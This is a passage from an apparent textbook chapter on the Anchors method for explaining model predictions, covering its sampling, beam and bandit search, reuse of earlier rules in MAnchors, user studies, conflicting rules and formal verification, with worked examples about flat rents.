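Alibi, a Python package that builds on the work of Ribeiro and colleagues, also offers two other ways to fill the gaps. It can put a placeholder for an unknown word in each gap, which is simple but produces sentences unlike any real review, or it can have a language model choose the words. If the language model fills all the gaps at once, neighbouring words may not fit together. Filling them one after another avoids this but takes longer.

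Unusual inputs can be informative, though. Ribeiro and colleagues also explained a system that answers questions about photographs, by changing the question but not the photograph. For a picture of a dog, the word "What" was an anchor for the answer "dog". The system answered "dog" even when asked "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" Nobody would ask that, but the answer shows how little the rest of the question affects the prediction.

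For photographs, the software divides the picture into patches of similar pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the patches in the rule and cover the rest with a different photograph. Their anchor for the prediction "beagle" consists of several parts of the dog. The network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90 per cent confidence for some images that showed those parts underwater, in the sky or on a human body. They concede that such images are quite unrealistic. Alibi can instead fill each patch outside the rule with that patch's average colour.

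Coverage is also hard to interpret for photographs. Goerke and Lang, in their chapter on an R package for anchors, point out that there is no obvious way to match the patches of one image with those of another. An analyst therefore can't tell from an anchor for one picture of a beagle which other pictures the anchor applies to.

### Filling in the rest of a table row

For tabular data, the analyst must first divide numeric features into intervals, often at their quantiles. Otherwise a predicate would require an exact value, such as an area of 50.3 square metres, and hardly any other case would satisfy it.

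Ribeiro and colleagues write that they fix the rule's predicates and sample the rest of the row as a whole from a validation data set. The features outside the rule fit together because they come from the same case, but they may not fit the features in the rule. Their description doesn't specify how a numeric feature gets its value when the rule gives only a range, such as "area above 20 square metres".

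According to Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*, Alibi's sampler first draws whole rows at random from the training data, then overwrites the features in the rule with values from rows that satisfy the rule. For the rule "area above 20 square metres", it takes the number of rooms from one random flat and the area from another that is larger than 20 square metres. The result can be a one-room flat of 60 square metres, which is also one of the imaginary flats used to compute the partial dependence curve.

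If a rule covers several features, Alibi takes their values from the same row when enough rows satisfy the whole rule. Otherwise it fills in some of the values separately, so even the values of the features in the rule may not fit together.

*MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) defines the sampling differently, keeping only the altered inputs from D that happen to satisfy the rule. If D draws whole rows from a table, every flat above 20 square metres keeps its own number of rooms, as in an M plot.

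Goerke and Lang describe a third method, which keeps the explained case's values for the features in the rule and replaces some of the other values with those of another random case. If the software does exactly this when the rule gives a range for a feature, it tests only one point in that range. For a flat of 50 square metres, it would test the rule "area above 20 square metres" only on flats of that size, although the rule also applies to much smaller ones.

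### An anchor for a large flat

Suppose a rental website marks a flat as expensive if its predicted rent is at least 600 euros. The case to explain is the three-room flat of 50 square metres, which has a predicted rent of 1,250 euros. The analyst splits area at 10, 20, 30 and 40 square metres, and the number of rooms at one and two. The table gives the coverage and precision of each rule with one predicate. "Whole rows" means each flat keeps its own number of rooms, and "mixed rows" means the area and number of rooms come from different flats, as in Alibi.

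| Rule | Coverage | Precision, whole rows | Precision, mixed rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 6/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Area above 10 m² | 5/6 | 4/5 | 11/15 |
| Area above 20 m² | 4/6 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Area above 30 m² | 3/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Area above 40 m² | 2/6 | 1 | 1 |
| More than 1 room | 4/6 | 1 | 4/6 |
| More than 2 rooms | 2/6 | 1 | 4/6 |

Four flats in the data are larger than 20 square metres, and all four are expensive, so the rule "area above 20 square metres" has a precision of 1 when we sample whole rows. When we mix values from different rows, four areas combine with three room counts to make 12 equally likely flats. One of them, a one-room flat of 30 square metres that does not exist in the data, has a predicted rent of only 450 euros. The precision is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92, and the rule fails the usual threshold of 0.95.

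"Area above 30 square metres" passes with either method, at the cost of covering three flats instead of four.

The results for rooms differ even more. With whole rows, "more than one room" is an anchor and covers the same four flats as "area above 20 square metres". With mixed rows, its precision is no higher than the empty rule's, because the prediction still depends on the area. The rival model looks up the rent by area alone, so rooms have no influence on its predictions. "More than one room" is still an anchor for that model with whole rows, but not with mixed rows.

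Using whole rows therefore has the same weakness as the M plot, which credits a feature with the effects of features correlated with it. Using mixed rows has the same weakness as the PD curve, which relies on extrapolation. A stated precision of 95 per cent means little unless the analyst also says how she filled in the other features.

### Building the rule one predicate at a time

With one possible predicate for each of 30 image patches, there are more than a billion rules, so testing them all is out of the question. Ribeiro and colleagues build rules up step by step instead:

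1. Start with the empty rule, which holds for every input.
2. Extend each current rule by one more predicate that is true of the case, in every possible way. Discard any new rule whose coverage is no larger than that of the best anchor so far.
3. Estimate which of the remaining rules have the highest precision, and keep the best B of them.
4. For each of these, keep sampling until it is clear whether its precision is above or below τ. If any of them are anchors, remember the one with the largest coverage.
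5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no rules are left to extend.

Discarding rules in step 2 is safe because adding a predicate never increases a rule's coverage. The search must end because each feature of the case can supply only a limited number of predicates. At worst, it reaches the rule that describes the case completely.

This is a beam search with beam width B. With B = 1 the search is greedy. It keeps only the most precise rule at each step, so it cannot undo a bad choice, and it stops at the first anchor it finds.

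When the analyst uses mixed rows, greedy search and beam search give different results for the flats. In the first round, "area above 30 square metres" and "area above 40 square metres" both have a precision of 1. A greedy search returns one of them, with a coverage of 3/6 or 2/6. A beam search with B = 10 keeps all the rules in the table and records "area above 30 square metres" as the best anchor so far. In the second round, it combines "area above 20 square metres" with "more than one room". The cheapest flat that satisfies both predicates has 30 square metres and two rooms, and its predicted rent is exactly 600 euros. The combined rule therefore has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 4/6, so it replaces the earlier one as the best anchor. No other rule covers more than four flats with enough precision, and the search ends.

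The winning rule covers the same four real flats as "area above 20 square metres" alone. Its second predicate excludes only imaginary flats.

### Deciding how many inputs to test

Most of the computing time goes into running the model on altered inputs. A few dozen inputs are often enough to show that a rule is poor, so testing every rule on the same large number would waste time. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat step 3 as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and wants to find the one that pays best in as few pulls as possible. Each rule is an arm, and pulling it means generating an altered input that satisfies the rule and running the model on it. The reward is 1 if the prediction is the same as for the case and 0 otherwise, so an arm's average reward is the rule's precision.

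The search chooses which rule to test next with the KL-LUCB algorithm from *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013). The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each rule's precision. When the beam width B is 1, it repeatedly tests two rules, the one with the highest estimated precision and the one with the highest upper bound among the rest. It stops when the second rule's upper bound exceeds the first rule's lower bound by no more than a tolerance, ε. For a wider beam, it compares the weakest of the B leading rules with the strongest of the others in the same way.

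The bounds use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly a probability q fits an observed share p:

kl(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. If a share p of n tested inputs got the same prediction as the case, the confidence interval contains every q for which

n × kl(p, q) ≤ β.

For a single bound on a single rule with a fixed number of tests, β = log(1/δ) gives an error risk of at most δ. With δ = 0.05, β is about 3.

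Suppose the analyst tests "area above 30 square metres" on 100 mixed flats and all 100 are expensive. With p = 1, the formula reduces to −100 × log(q) ≤ 3, so the lower bound is about 0.97. This is above 0.95, so the rule is an anchor. An unbroken run of 59 expensive flats would have been enough.

The rule "area above 20 square metres" takes more samples to decide. If 92 of 100 mixed flats are dear, its precision could be anywhere between about 0.84 and 0.97. The threshold of 0.95 lies inside this interval, so the analyst has to sample more flats. If 458 of 500 are dear, the upper bound is about 0.943, so she can reject the rule.

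Ribeiro and Singh's prototype used Hoeffding bounds, whose width doesn't depend on the observed precision. At δ = 0.05, a rule with no failures would need 600 tests to show a precision of 0.95 with Hoeffding bounds, compared with 59 with KL bounds. KL bounds are much tighter near 0 and 1, which helps because anchors always have a precision near 1.

In the full search, β has to be larger than 3 because the algorithm compares many rules and checks the bounds repeatedly, and each check is another chance of error. According to Seldon's *anchor base*, a reference page for Alibi, the number of candidate rules, the iteration and δ determine β.

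Ribeiro and colleagues set τ = 0.95, B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 for all their examples, and did not study how sensitive the results are to these values. With ε = 0.1, a rule can stay in the beam even if its precision is up to 10 percentage points lower than a discarded rule's. This makes the choice among candidates less reliable, but it doesn't weaken the final test against τ. For example, after 100 tests without a failure, "area above 30 square metres" has a lower bound of 0.97 and "area above 40 square metres" has an upper bound of 1. The difference of 0.03 is within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops comparing them. The two precisions are equal, so without a tolerance the algorithm would never finish.

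Alibi's default settings give a different search. Seldon's *anchor tabular distributed* lists defaults of 1 for the beam width, 0.15 for the tolerance and 0.1 for δ. The beam width matters most, because a width of 1 makes the search greedy, and a greedy search can miss a rule with larger coverage, as it does for the flats. Alibi also allows a default margin of 0.05 around the required precision, so a lower bound of 0.90 can be enough when τ is 0.95.

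### Long rules, empty rules and unreachable thresholds

If a case lies close to the point where the prediction switches from one category to another, small changes to almost any feature can switch it, so the rule has to fix most of the features. Ribeiro and colleagues show a prediction in which the model's probability was only 57 per cent and the anchor needed nine predicates. Such a rule applies to very few other cases and reveals little more than that the prediction was close to switching. They suggest that LIME may be more useful here because it shows which features push the prediction in which direction, although readers may still apply its explanation to too many other cases.

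The flat with 30 square metres and two rooms is exactly on the boundary at 600 euros. "Area above 30 square metres" does not hold for it, and with mixed rows none of its other single predicates is precise enough, so its shortest anchor has two predicates. The flat of 50 square metres has an anchor with one.

Conversely, the search can return an empty rule, one with no conditions. If 97 per cent of the altered inputs get the same prediction as the case, the empty rule has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 1, and the search ends without adding any conditions. This is common when one category is rare. Goerke and Lang had this problem with data on cervical cancer, where the great majority of women are healthy. They built a new perturbation distribution from a subset in which most women had cancer, so that the altered inputs led to more varied predictions and the search could find informative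 rules. But precision and coverage then refer to that subset. A rule that covers half of it may cover a much larger or smaller share of the women in the original data.

Coarse intervals can also prevent the search from finding an anchor. Suppose the analyst had cut area only at 20 square metres and rooms not at all. With mixed rows, no rule could then exclude the imaginary one-room flat of 30 square metres, and precision for the flat of 50 square metres could not exceed 11/12. According to the documentation of Alibi, which follows the definition of Ribeiro and colleagues, some searches cannot reach the required precision for this reason. The package then returns the best rule it found, even though it isn't an anchor, so the precision reported with each rule is worth checking. Finer intervals make failure less likely, but they also produce narrower rules.

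### Turning a quantity into categories

Whether a rule is an anchor depends on how often f(c′) equals f(c). When a model predicts a quantity, the two are rarely equal. No other flat in the data has the same predicted rent as the flat of 50 square metres, 1,250 euros, so the only anchor would be a rule that describes only this flat. The analyst therefore has to divide the predictions into categories first, as the letting website does with its limit of 600 euros.

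Goerke and Lang computed anchors for a model of daily bicycle rentals. Rentals had grown over time, so they fitted a straight trend line and trained a random forest to predict whether a day's rentals were above or below it. With τ = 0.9, the anchors contained only a few predicates for days that the forest classified confidently, and more for less clear-cut days.

The choice of categories affects the rule, even if the model and the flat stay the same. If the website raised its limit to 1,000 euros, the flat of 50 square metres would still be expensive. But with mixed rows, none of its single predicates would be precise enough, because a one-room flat of 60 square metres rents for 900 euros and a three-room flat of 30 square metres for 750. The rule "area above 40 square metres and more than one room" would be precise enough, with a coverage of 2/6. An analyst who has no natural limit, such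 as a legal maximum or a budget, should try several limits before drawing conclusions from one rule.

An anchor can explain the answer to any yes-or-no question about an output. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to an English-to-Portuguese translation system, where "this" becomes "esta", "este" or "isso" depending on the noun it refers to. They looked for the English words that guaranteed one of these forms, rather than explaining the whole translation. When the English sentence contained "this", "is" and "question", the translation included "esta", which is correct because the Portuguese word for "question" is feminine.

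### Choosing a few anchors to summarise a model

An anchor describes a model's behaviour on only some of the possible inputs. An analyst can cover more of them by computing an anchor for every case in a validation set, but this produces hundreds of overlapping rules. Submodular pick selects a small number of these rules, K, that together apply to as many cases as possible. It first takes the rule with the largest coverage, then repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most cases not yet covered, until it has K rules.

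For the flats, with mixed rows and the limit of 600 euros, the first choice is "area above 20 square metres and more than one room", which covers the four expensive flats. "Area above 30 square metres" covers three of the same four, so it would add nothing. The second choice is therefore "area at most 20 square metres", an anchor for the two cheap flats. Together, the two rules cover all six flats.

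"Submodular" means that returns diminish, so a rule never adds more cases to a collection of rules than it would add to a smaller part of that collection. This guarantees that choosing rules step by step covers at least 63 per cent as many cases as the best possible set of K rules. The step-by-step choice also favours rules with little overlap, which reduces the risk that two anchors with different predictions apply to the same case.

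In a test by Ribeiro and colleagues, anchors for a model of reoffending each covered 4.8 per cent of new cases on average, while ten selected anchors together covered about 50 per cent. Ten average anchors could cover at most 48 per cent without overlap, so the selected ones must have been broader than average. Ribeiro and Singh reported that two anchors covered 65 per cent of the cases in one data set and 81 per cent in another, and noted that both models behaved simply over much of their input space. A few anchors can summarise the simple part of a model, but the cases they leave out are likely to be the difficult ones near a boundary.

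In *Anchors*, computing each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Goerke and Lang estimate that the amount of computation grows at least with the square of the number of features, since more features mean both more candidates per round and more rounds.

### Reusing earlier rules

Yu and colleagues found that computing an anchor for one short film review took more than eight minutes on average when the model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a large language model. Their 2025 method, MAnchors, saves time by not starting every search from the empty rule.

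When MAnchors explains a case, it stores an unfinished rule from the search, with a precision of only about 0.8, which is still general enough to suit similar cases. Given a new case, MAnchors looks for the most similar earlier one. If none is similar enough, it runs the ordinary search. Otherwise it adapts the stored rule in two stages.

The first stage replaces each predicate with the closest match in the new case. For example, if the stored rule for a favourable review is the word "best" and the new review contains "nice" instead, the rule becomes "nice". A quick round of sampling then removes predicates that contribute little. The second stage continues the usual search from the adapted rule, adding predicates until the precision reaches 0.95.

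The table shows the average time per explanation, together with the reduction in the number of altered inputs.

| Data and model | Anchors | MAnchors | Speed-up | Fewer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, random forest | 8.51 s | 4.02 s | 2.11 | 54% |
| Income, neural network | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.87 | 51% |
| Income, boosted trees | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 1.76 | 46% |
| Film reviews, random forest | 32.10 s | 18.92 s | 1.69 | 32% |
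| Film reviews, Llama 3 | 513.06 s | 58.70 s | 8.74 | 87% |
| Photographs, YOLOv8 | 61.34 s | 31.91 s | 1.92 | 47% |

The gain is largest for large language models, because each run is slow and often costs money. For boosted trees, the method saves less than a tenth of a second per case. In these tests, it became faster only after about 100 earlier cases per category, so it doesn't help an analyst who wants to explain a single prediction.

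The rules become slightly worse. For Llama 3, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and average length rose from 4.3 to 5.4 predicates. With Gemma 2, a smaller language model, explaining film reviews was 4.6 times as fast, but coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues attribute the losses to stored cases that are not similar enough and so leave unhelpful predicates in the rule.

The matching in the first stage looks questionable for tables. It measures similarity by the difference between two numbers, so, taken literally, it could turn a predicate about an age of 40 into one about 40 working hours. Sampling would probably remove such a useless predicate, but that would take extra time.

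The tests also used a δ of 0.6, compared with 0.05 in the original paper, so a rule needed only 40 per cent confidence that it was precise enough to count as an anchor. With the bound for a single rule, ten tests without a failure would be enough, instead of 59. Both methods used the same setting, so the comparison is still fair, but the speed-ups may differ for an analyst who wants the stricter guarantee. The rule for a given case is also likely to depend on which cases came before it, because the search starts from whatever the memory contains.

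## How well anchors hold up in experiments and theory

The search for an anchor tests a rule on altered inputs, but people want to use the rule to predict what the model will do with real cases. Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well anchors serve this purpose compared with LIME. LIME generates altered versions of a case and fits a linear model to the original model's predictions for them, counting versions closer to the case more heavily. The explanation is a short list of features and their weights. A reader can add up the weights that apply to another case to estimate its prediction.

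### Simulated readers

The tests used three data sets, each with a yes-or-no outcome: whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, whether a released prisoner is arrested again, and whether a LendingClub loan goes bad. For each data set, the researchers trained a logistic regression, 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. They computed explanations for one set of cases and had simulated readers apply each explanation to a different set.

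A simulated reader of an anchor made a prediction only when the rule held. LIME's weights come with no statement of where they apply, so it is less clear what a reader would do with them. One simulated reader applied the weights to every case. Another applied them only when they gave a probability above a threshold, which the researchers set so that this reader was as precise as the anchors.

In the table, precision is the share of the reader's predictions that match the model's, and coverage is the share of cases for which the reader makes a prediction. All figures are percentages.

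| Data and model | Precision, anchors | Precision, LIME on every case | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, LIME with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
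| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

On real cases, the average anchor reached the required precision of 95 per cent in seven of the nine combinations and nearly reached it in the other two. This is useful evidence, because the search only ensures precision on altered inputs. But the rules are narrow. For example, the average anchor for the neural network that predicts rearrests applies to about one new case in 90.

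At equal precision, LIME covers more cases in five combinations and anchors cover more in four. LIME's weights therefore contain about as much information as the anchor rules. A real reader would have trouble using that information, though, because the researchers found the thresholds by looking at the test cases, and the right value varied from 67 to 91 per cent.

Whether anchors cover more than LIME also depends on how the explanations are chosen. With the boosted trees, neither method clearly covered more when the simulated reader saw several randomly chosen explanations, but anchors covered more at the same precision when submodular pick chose them.

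### Twenty-six students

A second experiment tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student first browsed ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation, then two. Students predicted the model's output for ten new cases before seeing any explanation, after seeing one, and after seeing two. Each student used LIME on either the income or the rearrest data and anchors on the other.

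They also predicted how a system would answer questions about two photographs, choosing from five answers. Here they saw only one kind of explanation for each photograph, and answered 20 questions before and after seeing the explanations.

The students were told to make a prediction only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Each cell in the table gives the precision of their predictions, followed by the percentage of cases they predicted, which Ribeiro and colleagues call perceived coverage.

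| Explanations seen | Income | Rearrest | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 / 79.6 | 83.1 / 63.5 | 61.5 / 39.8 | 68.4 / 30.8 |
| One from LIME | 68.3 / 89.2 | 98.1 / 55.4 | 57.5 / 71.5 | 76.3 / 54.2 |
| One anchor | 100.0 / 43.1 | 97.8 / 24.6 | 93.0 / 31.9 | 98.9 / 27.3 |
| Two from LIME | 89.9 / 78.5 | 72.9 / 63.1 | – | – |
| Two anchors | 87.4 / 62.3 | 95.8 / 45.4 | – | – |

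Students who saw anchors were right at least 93 per cent of the time in every condition except one. After two anchors for the income data, their precision was 87.4 per cent, slightly below the 89.9 per cent of students who had seen two LIME explanations. LIME was also slightly ahead after one explanation for the rearrest data. But its results were erratic, as a second explanation raised precision by 22 points on the income data and lowered it by 25 on the rearrest data.

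Students made predictions faster with anchors, averaging 4 to 14 seconds per prediction after seeing one anchor, depending on the task, compared with 9 to 29 seconds after one LIME explanation. Students commented that checking a rule was easier than combining weights, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors.

But the students also answered far fewer questions with anchors. Multiplying precision by perceived coverage gives a rough estimate of the share of all new cases they predicted correctly. On the income data, this was 44 per cent with no explanation, 43 after one anchor and 61 after one LIME explanation. On the rearrest data, the figures were 53, 24 and 54 per cent. In the two photograph tests, one anchor raised the share slightly, from 24 to 30 per cent and from 21 to 27, while one LIME explanation raised it to 41 in both. Anchors more clearly helped students recognise which cases they could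 predict, which is valuable mainly to someone who can set the doubtful ones aside rather than decide them all.

The samples were also small. If the students were evenly divided, about 13 saw each kind of explanation for each data set, so the perfect score after one anchor comes from fewer than 60 predictions. These students also made predictions for 43 per cent of the income cases, although the average anchor for that data set covers only 8 to 11 per cent. Either they saw unusually broad anchors or they also relied on the ten predictions they had looked at earlier.

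### When people have to answer every question

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found no clear benefit from anchors. They tested 32 undergraduates with a background in computer science or statistics, using one neural network for the income data and another for a set of short film reviews.

Participants first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made their predictions again. They could not look at the examples while predicting. In another version of the test, participants saw an explanation of the model's prediction for a case, then predicted its output for an edited version of that case.

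The table shows the change in accuracy after the explanations, in percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error. The first two columns and the last two divide the same answers in different ways. The prototype method explains a prediction by showing the most similar case the model has learned, and requires a model built for the purpose.

| Method | Film reviews | Income | New cases | Edited cases |
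|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |

The only statistically significant improvements are for LIME on the income data and the prototype method on edited cases. The changes for anchors are all positive but could easily be due to chance.

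The results probably differ mainly because Hase and Bansal required an answer to every question. When no anchor applies, a student can no longer choose "I don't know" and has to guess, and those guesses count towards the score. Hase and Bansal also tested students on equal numbers of cases the model got right and wrong. Someone who just judges whether a review is favourable would then score 50 per cent, whereas in an ordinary sample their score would match the model's accuracy.

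The baselines differ too. In the 2018 study, the explanations came after the unexplained round, so some of the improvement over that round may come from practice or from seeing more examples. Hase and Bansal showed the same examples both times. This removes the effect of extra examples, but participants still had more practice the second time. If practice helped, the benefit of the explanations would be smaller than it appears in the table. The 2018 comparison between anchors and LIME doesn't have this problem, because students saw both in the same order.

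If a participant remembers one anchor that covers 10 per cent of new cases, and her accuracy on those cases rises from 70 to 95 per cent, her overall accuracy rises by 2.5 points. That is far too little to detect with a margin of about 10 points. If she remembered enough anchors to cover half the cases, her overall accuracy would rise by 12.5 points, just outside the margin for new cases. The test is good evidence against a large benefit when people must answer everything from memory, but not against a small one. It had only about four participants for each combination of method and data set.

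Participants also rated the explanations, but Hase and Bansal found no sign that these ratings predicted how much an explanation helped with edited cases. The students' preference for anchors in the earlier study is therefore weak evidence that anchors are more useful.

### Words that get into a rule by accident

*A Sea of Words* (2022) is about anchors for text. A toy model can show one way they can mislead a reader. The model adds up the weights of the words in a review and predicts "favourable" if the total is above zero. The review contains "great" (+3), "lovely" (+1), "dull" (−1) and "slow" (−1), plus neutral words that never change. Its total is 2, so the prediction is favourable.

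The software has a one-half probability of replacing each weighted word outside the rule. If all replacements are neutral, "great" is a perfect anchor, because the total is 1 even when "dull" and "slow" both remain. If instead 8 per cent of replacements are "awful", which has a weight of −4, a single "awful" makes the prediction unfavourable. The precision of a rule that contains "great" is then the probability that no "awful" appears.

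| Rule | Precision, neutral replacements | Precision, 8% "awful" |
|---|---|---|
| great | 1 | 0.88 |
| great, lovely | 1 | 0.92 |
| great, lovely, dull | 1 | 0.96 |

With a required precision of 0.95, the anchor now needs three words. The review has only two positive words, so the rule must also contain "dull" or "slow". "Dull" is in the rule only because the software keeps the rule's words fixed, which stops "dull" from being replaced with "awful". A reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that "dull" helps to make this review favourable.

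A linear model fitted to the same altered reviews would avoid this mistake. It would give "dull" a negative weight, because 46 per cent of the altered reviews get a favourable prediction when the software keeps the word and 52 per cent do when it replaces it. An anchor states conditions that are together enough for a prediction, and these can include a condition that makes the prediction less likely.

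### Anchors that contradict each other

Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that two anchors with different predictions might apply to the same case. They considered this unlikely, because each rule is very precise and submodular pick favours rules with little overlap. They suggested alerting the user if it did happen, and perhaps raising the required precision.

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, checked how often anchors conflict. They repeated the 2018 set-up with the same three data sets, added random forests as a fourth kind of model, and computed anchors for all the validation cases. For every pair of rules with different predictions, they then used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true at once, to check whether some possible input satisfies both rules.

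They found conflicts in all 12 combinations. The table shows the percentage of pairs with different predictions that overlap.

| Model | Rearrest | Loans | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.25 | 1.18 | 3.27 |
| Boosted trees | 0.31 | 2.47 | 4.03 |
| Neural network | 0.52 | 1.07 | 3.61 |
| Logistic regression | 7.81 | 9.38 | 7.86 |

Even if only a small percentage of rule pairs conflict, each rule can conflict with many others. The boosted trees for income produced 565 rules and 3,195 conflicting pairs, so the average rule conflicts with about 11 others.

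Siala and colleagues suggest that conflicts depend on the model's accuracy, since the more accurate models tended to have fewer. The loan data do not fit this well, because logistic regression and the random forest were equally accurate on new loans, at about 83.5 per cent, but logistic regression had eight times the rate of conflicts. A more likely reason is that logistic regression is a simple model with broad anchors, as the coverage figures from 2018 show, and broad rules overlap more easily.

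The precision of each rule limits conflicts but does not exclude them. Take two anchors, A and B, with opposite predictions and the same perturbation distribution. The model gives any input in the overlap a single prediction, so that input is an exception to at least one of the rules. Exceptions make up at most a share 1 − τ of the inputs to which each rule applies, where τ is the required precision. Therefore

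P(A and B both apply) ≤ (1 − τ) × [P(A applies) + P(B applies)].

If τ is 0.95 and each rule covers 10 per cent of inputs, the overlap can be up to 1 per cent of all inputs, or a tenth of what each rule covers. A rule may also fall short of τ because of sampling error. If the accepted risk δ is 5 per cent per rule, an average of up to 28 out of 565 rules could fall short.

The limit also fails if the two rules refer to different distributions. This is normal for text and photographs, where the software alters the case being explained. It can also happen with tables if the software overwrites only some values in a row.

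Two anchors can conflict even in a dataset of six flats. When rules are tested on whole rows from the data, "more than one room" is a perfect anchor for an expensive flat, meaning one with a predicted rent of at least 600 euros. "Area at most 20 square metres" is a perfect anchor for a cheap one. No flat in the data meets both conditions, but a two-room flat of 20 square metres would. The model predicts a rent of 400 euros for that flat, so the first rule is wrong about it.

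The solver would report this pair as a conflict, although no real flat is affected. It uses only rules for single features, such as that an age of 17 cannot be above 30, and has none for implausible combinations of features. Some of the overlaps it finds may therefore contain no real people or loans. The original claim was about cases that occur in use, and the study does not measure how many real cases fall under contradictory anchors. It also does not test small sets of rules chosen by submodular pick. It does show that a full collection of anchors cannot be treated as a consistent description of the model.

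Checking all the pairs took at most 11 seconds per model, so an analyst could also use the method to get a warning before showing anyone a set of anchors.

### Checking a rule on every possible input

A solver can also check a single anchor against the model. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) does this for boosted trees. It calls an anchor optimistic if at least one possible input satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction.

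An introductory example uses a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. For a pit viper, which the model correctly classifies as a reptile, the anchor is "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same data set also meets these four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

To find such exceptions systematically, the researchers translate the model into logical and arithmetic constraints:

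1. Each yes-or-no feature becomes a variable that is true or false.
2. Each path through a tree becomes a statement that if the conditions on the path hold, the tree contributes the number in its leaf.
3. The score of a class is the sum of the contributions from its trees, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

The solver then looks for an input that satisfies the rule but for which the model gives another class the highest score. If it proves that no such input exists, the rule holds without exception.

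The same check can produce a rule that is guaranteed to hold. The procedure starts with all the feature values of the case and goes through them one by one. It removes a value if the solver proves that the prediction stays the same without it, and otherwise keeps it. For the pit viper, this gives "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail". The new rule excludes the toad, which has four legs and no tail, but it has six conditions instead of four. The result can also depend on the order of removal. Finding the shortest rule is believed to be harder.

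In tests on five data sets, more than 99 per cent of anchors were optimistic for two of them and more than 80 per cent for another two. LIME was not consistently better or worse in this respect, but it more often included unnecessary conditions, which the researchers call being pessimistic.

These percentages show how rarely anchors hold without exception, but they do not measure how often anchors are wrong. Anchors are allowed some exceptions. One with a precision of 95 per cent may have exceptions in 5 per cent of the inputs on which the software tests it. A rule that leaves ten yes-or-no features open applies to 1,024 combinations, and a single exception among them makes it optimistic. A rule that fails once in 1,024 therefore counts the same as one that fails half the time.

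The check also weights every combination equally, however improbable. It rejects "area above 20 square metres" because of the imaginary one-room flat of 30 square metres. Even a PD curve gives such a flat only limited weight in its average.

However, the toad is a real animal in the data, and a user who reads "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins" as a definition of what the model classifies as a reptile would be wrong about it. Rare exceptions also matter more when someone can search for them. An applicant who learns which conditions supposedly guarantee a loan could look for an unusual combination that breaks the rule. A probability under a chosen distribution then offers little protection, because the applicant does not draw from that distribution.

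Formal explanations can become more like anchors, because they can take constraints on the inputs into account, as Siala and colleagues note. If the analyst adds the constraint that one-room flats never exceed 20 square metres, the rule "area above 20 square metres" holds for all remaining flats and passes the formal test. She then has to specify which inputs are possible, just as the user of an anchor has to choose how to generate altered inputs.

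Unlike anchors, the formal method is not model-agnostic, because the solver needs the model's full structure. For boosted trees, Ignatiev and colleagues report that its run times were generally comparable to those of LIME and anchors. They also report that restricted versions of the search were far more efficient with their encoding of boosted trees than with an earlier encoding of neural networks.

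### Reading rules off a surrogate tree

Another alternative is to replace the model with one made of rules. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) trains a small decision tree to imitate the model. The conditions on a case's path through the tree form the rule for its prediction. Every case ends in exactly one leaf, so these rules can never contradict each other.

The comparison between the tool and anchors used 100 people from the income data, with boosted trees as the model. The surrogate trees had a maximum depth of three, four or five conditions and matched the model's predictions in 92 to 95 per cent of cases. The table leaves out the trees of depth four, which gave similar results.

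| Method | Required precision | Cases with a rule | Conditions | Precision | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.80 | 100% | 1.6 | 0.887 | 0.234 | 0.293 |
| Anchors | 0.95 | 100% | 2.7 | 0.930 | 0.174 | 0.303 |
| ReasonX, depth 3 | 0.80 | 81% | 3.0 | 0.964 | 0.607 | 0.015 |
| ReasonX, depth 3 | 0.95 | 70% | 3.0 | 0.979 | 0.694 | 0.009 |
| ReasonX, depth 5 | 0.80 | 92% | 4.2 | 0.967 | 0.511 | 0.016 |
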